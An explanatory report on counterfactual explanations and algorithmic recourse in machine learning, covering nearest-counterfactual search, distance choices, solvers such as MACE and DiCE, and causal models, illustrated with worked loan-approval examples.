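# Counterfactual explanations of machine learning models: nearest and causal variants, and their use for audit and for recourse

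## Background: automated decisions and "what if" statements

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to a machine learning model would have had to differ for the model to return a different, specified output. A common example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagined an applicant who is told that the lender refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation does not describe the inside of the model, which may contain millions of interacting variables. Wachter and colleagues considered this its main advantage, because a person can use the explanation without understanding how the model works.

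They were writing about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal data, and the disputed "right to explanation" that some readers had found in it. They proposed that an explanation should help a person understand why a decision came out as it did, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for a better result next time. Counterfactual explanations were meant to support all three aims at once, and much of the later literature is about whether they can.

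### Scores, thresholds and targets

In this report, a machine learning model is a function that takes a list of features, recorded facts about a person such as age, salary or savings, and returns a number, the score. Developers fit the function to records of past cases. Whoever uses the model then picks a threshold and approves the people whose scores reach it. Each possible combination of features can be treated as a point in a space. The threshold splits that space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, which meet at the decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation for a refused person identifies a point in the region of approvals.

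*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds her salary to five times her bank balance, and the lender approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Her total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so the lender refuses her.

She is $25,000 short and could make up the difference in many ways. She would be approved with a salary of $100,000 and the same balance, a balance of $30,000 and the same salary, or a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000. Each of these gives a true counterfactual explanation of the refusal. The nearest counterfactual is the input that would be approved and is closest to her actual one, by some chosen measure of distance.

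In this case anyone who sees the scoring rule can work out the alternatives, but most models are too complex for that. Even a small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained on three facts about each law student had 941 adjustable weights.

Feature attribution, the other common kind of explanation, divides the model's score among the features. In SHAP, a widely used method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the score equals the model's average score plus one contribution from each feature. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change that would alter the decision. The contributions may not reveal such a change, because a feature can have a large weight in the score and still make no difference to the decision, as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) demonstrates.

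The lender uses the score to estimate whether the applicant would repay, which nobody can know on the day she applies. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the same problem in a school that wants to know whether a student cheated but has only the submitted answers. The real quantity, such as actual repayment, is the target, usually written Y, and the model's output is the prediction, Ŷ.

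A model's prediction can differ from the actual outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a young borrower with a high salary and little debt who is very likely to repay, but who defaults after losing her job or having an accident. Lenders also refuse some people who would have repaid. Any threshold produces some errors of both kinds, and Freiesleben and colleagues hold that choosing how much error to risk is an ethical decision, which the decision maker cannot leave to statistics. Besides chance, errors can come from the model's probabilities, which are estimated from data, and from wrong figures in the lender's file.

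Following advice drawn from a counterfactual may change the prediction without changing the target. Suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from her brother for the week when the lender checks her account. Her balance reaches $30,000 and she gets the loan, but she is presumably no more likely to repay it than before. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) call a change that shifts only the prediction "gaming" and one that also shifts the target "improvement".

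### What makes a counterfactual true

The statement "If her balance had been $30,000, the lender would have approved her" cannot be checked just by looking at what happened, because her balance was not $30,000. This raises the question of what would make it true.

The philosopher David Lewis opened his book on counterfactuals with the sentence that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, quotes his explanation that kangaroos topple over in any state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles the actual one as much as their having no tails permits. A world where tailless kangaroos use crutches is irrelevant, because it differs from ours more than the supposition requires.

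Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave a rule for when a "what if" statement is true. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and the more similar it is to the actual world, the closer it is. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. It also holds trivially when A is impossible. When there are closest worlds with A, the rule simply requires C to be true in all of them.

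The counterfactual is true because, in the closest worlds where the applicant has $30,000 in the bank, she still earns $75,000 and the lender still applies the same formula, so her score is $225,000 and she gets the loan. Worlds where the lender has also raised its threshold are less close, because supposing that she has $30,000 gives no reason to change the threshold.

This account depends almost entirely on the notion of similarity between worlds. Lewis required that the ordering rank any two worlds, with ties allowed, and that the actual world be closer to itself than any other world is, but he thought some vagueness should remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with New York and San Francisco, which are similar in cost of living but quite different in topography.

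If we suppose that the loan applicant had earned a higher salary, it is unclear which world is closest to the actual one. It could be a world that preserves a particular fact, her $25,000 balance, or one that preserves a regularity, the share of her pay that she saves, in which case she would have more in the bank. Lewis said that similarities of fact trade off against similarities of law, but he did not say how to weigh them, and a saving habit is hardly a law of nature in any case. The choice can matter a great deal to the applicant, because a modest raise might bring her to the threshold only if her savings also grow.

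The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts from the mechanisms that produce the facts. His tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and of unobserved background factors. Karimi and colleagues supply a convenient one for the loan case, in which people who hope to buy a home save 30 per cent of their salary:

balance := 0.3 × salary + U

Here U stands for everything else that affects a person's balance, such as an inheritance or an expensive divorce. Nothing in the model causes salary, so its value comes from outside. The sign := means that salary and U produce the balance, but the balance does not produce the salary. One could solve the equation for salary, but the result would be absurd as a causal claim, since a $3,000 gift paid into the applicant's account does not bring her a $10,000 raise.

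A causal graph shows the same model without the quantities. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, so the graph for this example is salary → balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that a graph contains strictly less information than the equations. The graph here shows that the balance depends on the salary, but not how much.

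An intervention, written do(X := a), sets a variable X to a value a from outside and lets the effects follow. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged. Researchers aim for something similar in randomised drug trials. They assign the drug by coin flip, so that education and health insurance, which would ordinarily influence who takes it, no longer do.

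In the loan example, the arrow runs from salary to balance, so intervening on balance has different effects from intervening on salary. The intervention do(balance := $30,000) removes the saving equation and the arrow into balance, and the salary stays at $75,000. An intervention on salary keeps the saving equation, so each additional $1,000 of pay adds $300 in savings.

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) uses these equations to define when a counterfactual is true. "Y would have been y, had X been x" is true of a person if the equations yield y for her after one replaces the equation for X with X = x. Her background factors stay as they actually were, so one must first infer them from what is known about her. A counterfactual defined this way is called a structural counterfactual. The definition removes the puzzle about the higher salary, at least for anyone who accepts the saving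 equation, because her balance would have risen too.

Pearl considers it a clear advantage that his account does not depend on similarity between worlds. His example is the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started", which most people accept. The philosopher Kit Fine objected to Lewis in 1975 that a world in which Nixon pressed the button but somebody had disconnected the switch is more like ours than a world in ruins. On Pearl's account the sentence is true, because pressing the button does not require a disconnected switch, so the surgery on the equations leaves the wiring unchanged.

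Still, the two accounts are closer than the example suggests. Pearl notes that his procedure can be interpreted in terms of possible worlds, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar. Lewis's closest-world rule covers a supposition of any form, whereas the original structural account, as Pearl acknowledges in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, excludes suppositions of the form "had X been this or that". This limit probably matters little for loans, because an explanation can name a definite salary or balance. A more serious problem with the structural approach is that somebody has to supply the equations, and if the applicant does not actually save 30 per cent of her pay, the conclusion about her savings is wrong.

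Wachter and colleagues took the phrase "closest possible world" from this tradition, though they thought their method of altering variables was closer to Pearl's surgeries than to anything in Lewis. They acknowledged that they used no causal model. Their method treats the features as if they were independent, so raising the salary does not change the balance. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and that counterfactual explanations can be useful without them. Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the recipient wants to find out.

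### Three questions about a refusal

An *audit explanation* is meant to show a model's behaviour to someone who wants to check it, who may be an inspector or the applicant. The behaviour in question is how the model maps features to scores, and anyone with access to the model can investigate it by entering different inputs and recording the outputs. In the loan case, a dollar in the bank counts for as much as five dollars of salary, however the applicant came by her savings, so an audit explanation can vary one feature while holding the other fixed.

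Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a different decision in the future by changing their situation, and a recourse recommendation is advice on which actions would bring that decision about. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) begin with an example in which a bank refuses a mortgage to a 28-year-old software engineer, who wants to know why and what she can do about it. They argue that explaining the refusal requires knowing only how the model's inputs relate to its predictions, while recommending an action also requires knowing the causal relations among the inputs. Those relations are facts about the engineer's life, so experimenting with the bank's model cannot reveal them.

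A person who asks whether a decision was wrong is moving towards contestation, which means challenging a past decision as mistaken rather than changing oneself to get a different one. Freiesleben and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the prediction target, which in lending is whether the applicant would repay. A person who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct, because she would not have repaid as things stood, and looks for a way to change both her prospects of repaying and the lender's answer, whereas a person who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid all along. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also separates contestability from recourse, and defines contestability by the information a person needs as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision.

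The same counterfactual can be very useful for one of these questions and useless for another. Suppose the applicant learns that she would have got the loan with a balance of $30,000. If she had $31,000 in the bank at the time and the lender recorded $25,000 by mistake, she has all she needs to demand a reversal. If the lender's figure was right, the counterfactual is still true of the model, but it is no evidence about whether she would have repaid.

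## The nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues gave all their explanations the same form: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. They considered the nearest counterfactual, which changes the values as little as possible, the ideal explanation.

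This form comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows p only if S would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and colleagues changed the condition to "If q were false, S would not believe p", and argued that q then explains why S believes p, even when q has no bearing on whether p is true. Their example is someone who considers another person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but is no evidence for it. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a credit score can accurately describe a model that has learned a worthless pattern.

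A counterfactual explains an output by naming the outside facts on which it depends, so the recipient doesn't need to open the black box, although whoever computes the explanation usually does. Wachter and colleagues doubted that a description of a model's inner workings could ever mean much to a lay person, noting that the best networks of the time had more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items.

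### The search

Developers fit a network to past cases by adjusting its weights. Wachter and colleagues used the same machinery in reverse. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the input, looking for the x′ that solves

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, x′ a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the model's score for it and y′ the desired score. The squared term measures how far the candidate's score is from the desired score, and d measures how far the candidate is from the actual input. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d.

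For any fixed λ, the solution is a compromise between the two terms. Maximizing over λ removes this compromise, because the penalty grows without bound for any candidate that misses the desired score. Only candidates that hit the score exactly keep the total finite, and the minimization selects the closest of these. In practice λ cannot be infinite, so one solves for x′ with a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough.

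The loan applicant from the previous section has a balance of $25,000, which leaves her total $25,000 short. If the search may change only her balance, an increase of b thousand dollars adds 5b thousand to the total, so the search minimises λ(25 − 5b)² + b. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 5 − 1/(50λ), or no change if this is negative. With λ = 0.001 her balance does not change, because the penalty for falling short is too small to justify an increase. The search returns a balance of $28,000 with λ = 0.01, $29,800 with λ = 0.1, and $29,980 with λ = 1. These balances approach $30,000 without reaching it, so a lender that stops the search early should check that the model would approve the result.

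A neural network has no such solution, so the search uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the objective along each feature, and takes many small steps downhill. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and reported that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well. The search can end in a local minimum, where every small step raises the objective although a lower point exists elsewhere, so they ran each search several times from random inputs and kept the best result. They suggested that the other end points could serve as additional explanations.

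### The choice of distance

The objective leaves the distance d open, and the choice strongly affects which counterfactual is nearest. The simplest candidate is the L1, or Manhattan, distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes. The applicant can close her gap with $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in her bank balance. Plain L1 gives a dollar of salary and a dollar of bank balance equal weight, so the nearest counterfactual is the one with the higher balance.

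A dollar of salary and a dollar of savings are hardly comparable, however, and features such as age do not come in dollars at all. The published version of the paper, unlike the first preprint, divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of a feature is the median distance between each person's value and the median value in the data set. For five balances of $20,000, $23,000, $25,000, $27,000 and $90,000, the median is $25,000, the distances from it are $5,000, $2,000, $0, $2,000 and $65,000, and the MAD is $2,000. The $90,000 balance has no effect on this result, but it would greatly inflate the standard deviation.

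If the MAD is $20,000 for salaries and $2,000 for balances, the salary increase has a scaled distance of 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25, and the balance increase has one of 5,000 / 2,000 = 2.5. The nearest counterfactual is now the one with the higher salary. If balances varied more, with a MAD of $5,000, the balance increase would have a scaled distance of 1.0 and would be nearest again. The nearest counterfactual can therefore change with the other people in the data set, even when the applicant and the model stay the same.

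The Euclidean distance, which squares the changes before adding them, gives different answers again. It makes one large change expensive compared with several small ones and so spreads the change over all the features, whereas L1 tends to concentrate it in a few. With the same assumed deviations, four reasonable distances yield four explanations of one refusal:

| Distance | Salary in the nearest counterfactual | Balance in the nearest counterfactual |
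|---|---|---|
| L1, in dollars | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Euclidean, in dollars | about $75,960 | about $29,810 |
| L1, scaled | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Euclidean, scaled | $95,000 | $26,000 |

All four are true, and nothing in the model is a reason to prefer one. Wachter and colleagues accepted that the right distance depends on the case, and thought several explanations from different nearby worlds would often be more informative than a single closest one.

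The choice of distance has a large effect on real data too. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from census records who earns a high income, and computed near-exact counterfactuals for 500 people with an unfavourable prediction. Age changed in 13.2 per cent of the counterfactuals when distance was the number of features changed, in 20.4 per cent under L1, and in 84.4 per cent under L∞, which measures only the largest single change. An auditor checking whether the model relies on age could therefore get quite different impressions depending on the distance used. Under L∞, every other feature can change by as much as the largest change without adding to the distance, so some of the age changes may have been unnecessary. Others did matter,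 because the L∞ distance rose by about a third on average when the researchers prohibited changes of age.

### Law students and diabetes risk

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments. They trained their 941-weight network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change about a student for the network to predict a score of 0, the average.

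In the preprint, the researchers first used plain Euclidean distance. One student had an exam score of 30.5, a grade-point average of 3.3, and race recorded as 0, where the only valid values were 0 and 1. Her nearest counterfactual had an exam score of 30.7, an average of 3.7 and a race of −0.65. Another student's had a race of 2.02. To rule out such values, the researchers ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. The first student's counterfactual then had an exam score of 31.2 and an average of 4.4. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large improvement in grades added little to the distance. After the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual had an exam score of 33.0 and unchanged grades, which is at least a result that could be explained to a student.

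The published version reports results for five students and uses L1 distance scaled by MAD. None of the five counterfactuals changes the grade-point average. Three change only the entrance exam (LSAT) score, and the two for Black students also change race, as in "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". Wachter and colleagues concluded from this that the prediction depended on race. The preprint showed four students, all with race recorded as 0, and reported that the corrected search never produced a counterfactual that changed race. Both reports were accurate, so a handful of counterfactuals that leave race unchanged is weak evidence that a model does not use race.

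In the other experiment, a similar network estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The researchers looked for the smallest change, measured by the scaled L1 distance, that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, and kept every variable within the range of the training data. The resulting explanations were short. One woman would have scored 0.51 with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, another with a level of 169.5, and a third with a level of 160.5 and a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3.

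These results show that the search runs easily and that L1 keeps the explanations short. They are examples rather than a test of usefulness, since no student or patient had to understand a decision, contest it or act on it. Some of the explanations could not serve as advice. For one student whose predicted score was well above average, the explanation was that an exam score of 32.4 instead of 48 would have made her predicted score average.

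### Adversarial examples

Researchers in computer vision had been running almost the same search to produce adversarial examples. These are inputs that resemble real data but that a model misclassifies, often because somebody has altered them for that purpose. One classifier, for example, labelled a turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues described such an alteration as "a counterfactual by a different name" and recommended the field's optimisation methods. They objected only that the standard methods make tiny changes to many variables, and that the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real ones. They warned that a search for the closest possible world must find one that could exist, and did not think counterfactuals would be reliable for images until researchers could better characterise the space of real images.

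Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agreed that counterfactuals and adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem but denied that they are the same thing. He did not think the distance function separates them either, because an attacker may want a realistic input as much as an explainer does. He argued instead that the model must misclassify an adversarial example, while it may classify a counterfactual rightly or wrongly. His example is an image classifier that is never mistaken, which would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Starting from a picture of a 3, the search could still find the nearest picture that the model labels as a 9, and that picture really would show a 9.

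Freiesleben's criterion explains why the same search tends to produce explanations for loan decisions and attacks on image classifiers. Images have so many dimensions that the training data cover only a tiny part of the space, and pictures of different things lie far apart in it. A nearby input with a different label is therefore likely to fall outside the training data, where the model predicts poorly. This is less likely in tables with a few meaningful columns, but still possible. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

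The criterion is harder to apply outside image recognition. Anyone can look at a digit and say what it is, but the correct label for a hypothetical loan applicant with $30,000 in the bank depends on whether she would repay, which nobody has observed. The output of the search therefore does not show whether it is a genuine explanation or a way to fool the lender. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. This is compatible with Freiesleben's view, since he distinguishes explanations from adversarial examples by how the output relates to the true label, which the algorithm does not have.

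Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, which is that closeness matters more for explanations than for attacks. An attack still works if a slightly smaller change would have been enough, but a counterfactual that is not the closest can mislead. Suppose two inputs would both get the loan, and the farther one differs from the nearer only in that the applicant is a man. Gender does not affect the model's decision, but a woman who receives the farther input as her explanation will conclude that it does, even though the explanation is true.

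### What the solvers guarantee

It therefore matters whether a method finds the nearest counterfactual. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard for neural networks and for models built from many decision trees, so no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the model grows. Each method gives up guaranteed closeness, a guaranteed answer for everyone, speed, or the ability to work without full access to the model.

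Gradient search is fast and can handle large networks, but it does not guarantee finding the closest counterfactual. Random restarts only improve the odds, and a run may end without finding any input that the model would approve. The search also needs a slope to follow, and a decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the original method does not work on trees.

Integer programming is an older technique for optimising a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. When the model's score is a weighted sum, as in the loan case, a standard solver can return a provably optimal answer, and it handles yes-or-no features naturally. The solver needs all the model's weights, and the answer is guaranteed to be optimal only for the problem as encoded. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues tested one such method on logistic regression, a model of this kind. It found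 an acceptable counterfactual for everyone in two data sets, but for only 18 per cent of people in the census data with the L1 distance, because it could not enforce the right type of value for every feature.

MACE translates the model and the distance into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. It uses the solver to check whether an approved input exists within a given distance, then narrows the range. For the loan applicant, with L1 distance in dollars, the solver would find an approved input within $8,000, prove that there is none within $4,000, find one within $6,000 and within $5,000, and prove that there is none within $4,500. After these five queries, the nearest counterfactual must lie more than $4,500 and at most $5,000 away. Each further query halves that range. The search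 can therefore return a counterfactual whose distance from the applicant is within any chosen margin ε of the minimum, along with a proven lower bound on that minimum.

MACE found a counterfactual for every person in the tests, and its counterfactuals were closer than those of the rival methods by an average of 70 per cent on census data, 75 per cent on credit data and 21 per cent on bail data. One rival searches the data set for the most similar real person with the other outcome. This never fails and never produces an impossible person, but the person it finds can be very far away. The drawback of MACE's certainty is the computing time it takes. The networks in the tests had two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and Karimi and colleagues left larger models to future work. Many other methods, such as genetic algorithms, need only the model's outputs and not its internal workings, but they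 generally cannot prove that their answer is the nearest.

### Several counterfactuals at once

A single nearest counterfactual may describe a change that the recipient cannot make or does not care about, so many methods return a set of counterfactuals. However, the second-nearest counterfactual is usually almost identical to the nearest, such as a balance of $30,001 instead of $30,000, and so offers no real alternative.

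MACE handles this by adding a constraint after each answer that the next one must differ from all the previous ones. For a borrower with a bill of $370 and a latest payment of $40, who was predicted to default, it produced three counterfactuals: a payment of $1,448 with spending almost unchanged, a bill of zero with a payment of $1,241, and a bill of zero with a payment of $390 and a graduate degree.

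*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which searches for all k counterfactuals together by gradient descent. Its objective adds up their misses and their distances from the person's input, then subtracts a reward for diversity. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals, it equals 1 − 1 / (1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and approaches 1 as they separate. DiCE also replaces the squared miss with a penalty that drops to zero once the score is safely past the threshold, because an applicant who is approved gains nothing from a higher score.

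Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with random restarts, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed as a way to produce varied counterfactuals. On loan data, nearly all the counterfactuals from random restarts were valid and distinct. On bail data, where only one feature is continuous, most were duplicates or did not change the decision when the researchers asked for ten. With DiCE, close to 100 per cent were valid and distinct on all four data sets. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the person than those of the simpler gradient methods, which is unavoidable because counterfactuals cannot all be close to the person and far from one another.

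The researchers also tried to measure how much a set of counterfactuals conveys about the model. They used a very simple classifier to predict the model's decisions on new inputs by checking whether each input was closer to the original person or to one of at most ten counterfactuals. It did about as well as LIME, an explanation method that fits a linear model to 5,000 sampled points. The classifier stood in for a human reader, so the result is only weak evidence of what actual people would learn from the counterfactuals.

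DiCE guarantees neither validity nor closeness. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that 96 to 100 per cent of DiCE's outputs were valid on three data sets about income and credit, and 68 to 99 per cent on hospital triage records. DiCE is still a common reference point. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it, with MAD-scaled distances, as one of its baselines, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) takes it as a starting point.

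### Errors in the file

None of these distances accounts for how one feature affects another. Wachter and colleagues left out causal models partly because such models are difficult to build. They also wanted people to be able to use a counterfactual to check their data for relevant mistakes, and they thought it sensible to treat such mistakes as independent. For example, a clerk who mistypes the balance does not change the salary field.

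They connected this with the L1 distance through the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and long tails. If the errors in each field follow this distribution independently, the probability of a set of errors is proportional to exp(−Σₖ |errorₖ| / sₖ), where sₖ is the typical size of an error in field k, so the most probable set has the smallest scaled L1 total. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the most likely combination of recording errors that could have led the lender to refuse the applicant a loan, and it shows her which entries to check first.

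This is a good argument for L1 but a weaker one for scaling by MAD. The MAD measures how much people's true balances differ, but under this argument the scale should be the typical size of a mistake. Salaries, for example, may vary widely and still be copied correctly from a tax return. Errors in different fields may also not be independent, for instance when the lender confuses two applicants and every field is wrong, or when one field is calculated from another.

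Even so, the argument supports using the nearest counterfactual to check a file against the facts. It does not apply to an applicant who plans to ask for a raise, because a raise would probably change her savings too.

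## Counterfactuals as actions with consequences

A nearest counterfactual describes an input that the model would approve, but not how a refused applicant could reach it. Karimi and colleagues made this objection in *Algorithmic Recourse*, the paper that supplied the loan case. They were criticising a common way of turning explanations into advice: find the nearest approved input, subtract the person's actual input and recommend the difference. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu had refined this method in 2019 by minimising the burden of the change on the person and excluding impossible changes, such as growing younger, but they still took the actions directly from the counterfactual.

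Karimi and colleagues identified two assumptions behind this procedure. The first is that a person who makes the listed changes will end up at the counterfactual input. The second is that a nearer input always takes less effort to reach.

The assumption that the person arrives at the stated input holds if no feature affects any other, or if the person changes some features and holds the rest fixed. Suppose the lender uses the scaled L1 distance and tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a salary of $100,000 and the same $25,000 in the bank. If she saves 30 per cent of her pay, a $25,000 raise will add $7,500 to her savings, and she would have to get rid of that money to arrive at the stated input. Holding a feature fixed can therefore take effort, which the distance leaves out because the feature has not changed.

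Karimi and colleagues turned this into a theorem (Proposition 3.1). A feature's descendants are the features reachable from it by following the arrows of the causal graph. Suppose a person changes exactly the features that differ between her input and the nearest counterfactual, and lets any effects on the other features follow. In general, she will arrive at the counterfactual if and only if the features she changes have no descendants among those she does not change.

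The proof is short. A feature that is not a descendant has the same causes as before, with the same values, so it stays the same. If there are no descendants, every feature has the value that the counterfactual gives it. If there are descendants, at least one has a cause with a new value, so its own value usually changes too. The exceptions are equations with flat stretches, where a small change in the cause leaves the effect unchanged. The proof excludes these cases as rare.

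According to the proposition, the person is also guaranteed a favourable decision under the same condition. But an applicant who doesn't reach the exact counterfactual can still get the loan. With the $25,000 raise, the applicant's balance rises to $32,500 and her score to $262,500, far above the threshold of $225,000. She gets the loan, but has worked much harder than necessary. The bank balance has no descendants in this model, so advice to add $5,000 to it would work exactly as stated. However, advice limited to such features would rule out a second job, and Karimi and colleagues thought this restricted people needlessly.

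### Abduction, action and prediction

How large a raise does the applicant need? The answer is a structural counterfactual, which Pearl's method computes in three steps.

*Abduction* infers her background factors from the facts about her. The saving equation gives $25,000 = 0.3 × $75,000 + U, so U = $2,500. She has $2,500 more in the bank than the saving rate alone would give her.

*Action* replaces the equation for the variable she changes. For a raise to $85,000, the salary becomes the constant $85,000, and the saving equation stays in place.

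The *prediction* step computes the outcome from the altered equations and her own background factors. Her balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her score becomes $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, exactly the threshold.

She therefore needs a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 that seemed necessary. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the score directly and another 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 dollars through her savings, for a total of 2.5, and $25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000.

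When the background factor U is simply added on, as it is here, it cancels out and need not be calculated. A feature's new value is its old value, plus what its equation gives for the new causes, minus what it gave for the old ones. The new balance is therefore $25,000 + $25,500 − $22,500 = $28,000. In a larger model, one applies this rule to each feature in causal order, starting with the features that the person changes.

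The standard intervention do(X := a) does not always describe a person's action well. Suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from her family and also gets a $2,000 raise. The intervention do(balance := $30,000) cuts the arrow from salary to balance, as if she had stopped saving. She would actually go on saving, and her balance would reach $30,600. Karimi and colleagues call an action like the loan an additive intervention, because it adds to a variable without disabling its usual causes. An insulin injection is also additive, since the patient's body continues to regulate insulin. The standard intervention does suit a greenhouse, which cuts the link between a field's altitude and its temperature. Some actions also change several features at once, as when a better-paid job raises a person's income and resets her length of employment to zero.

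Ignoring consequences made the advice to the loan applicant too demanding, and in other cases it makes the advice fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine an agricultural team that wants a higher yield from its rice paddy and can mainly choose where to put it. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground, with every other feature unchanged. But if each 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C, the move also cools the paddy, and the predicted yield may not improve.

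*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which one can calculate the failure. A lender approves a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. The applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so she seems to need 0.5 more income. But if her spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, she needs a raise of 0.5 / (1 − α), which is 1 unit if α is 0.5 and 2.5 units if α is 0.8. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

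### The cheapest sufficient action

Karimi and colleagues proposed searching over actions directly. Their minimal-intervention problem is to find

argmin over A of cost(A; x), subject to h(F_A(F⁻¹(x))) being favourable

where x is the person's input, A a set of interventions that she can carry out, and h the lender's model. F stands for the structural equations. F⁻¹ recovers her background factors from her features, which is the abduction step, and F_A runs the equations as altered by A. A further constraint can require the resulting input to be realistic.

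The solution never costs more than a feasible action taken from a nearest counterfactual, provided that the action works, because the search by definition covers that action too. The experiments were meant to show how much lower the solution's cost is.

In the loan case, the researchers divided each change by the feature's range in simulated data. By this measure, the $10,000 raise was about half as large a change as the nearest counterfactual, which was $5,000 more in the bank. The choice of distance still matters, since the $5,000 is the smaller change in plain dollars.

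The other experiment used German credit records with four features: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. The researchers drew the causal graph themselves and estimated the equations by linear regression. The model classed one 32-year-old man, who had a credit of $1,938 over 24 months, as a risky customer. His nearest counterfactual differed only in age, so the advice would have been to wait six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. It required 42 per cent less effort, as measured by the cost function. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than minimal interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree.

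These differences are sizeable, but they come from calculations that assume the fitted equations are true. No borrower followed the advice, and the experiment could not have revealed an error in the equations.

### When nobody knows the equations

Karimi and colleagues acknowledged that the true causal model is rarely known, but argued that advice drawn from nearest counterfactuals also depends on causal assumptions. It assumes that the features are independent or that people can hold them fixed without effort. Nobody can recommend an action without assuming something about its effects. This is a fair reply to anyone who gives advice without a causal model, but the equations of the true model are usually still unknown.

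More data will not always supply them either. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that two causal models can make the same predictions for every observation and every experiment but different predictions about what would happen to a particular person.

The simplest such pair comes from Plečko and colleagues. X is 0 or 1 and could stand for whether a person has taken a course in managing money. W measures her finances, and the lender approves her if W is at least 1. The background factor U follows a bell curve centred on 0. In both models, W = U for people who have not taken the course. For people who have, W = 1 + U in one model and W = 1 − U in the other.

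A bell curve is symmetric, so U and −U have the same distribution. Both models therefore predict that people without the course will average 0 and people with it will average 1, with the same spread. A randomised trial of the course would give the same results under either model. Consider a refused applicant who has not taken the course and has W = 0.5, so U = 0.5. If she takes it, W rises to 1.5 under one model and she gets the loan, but under the other it stays at 0.5 and the lender refuses her again.

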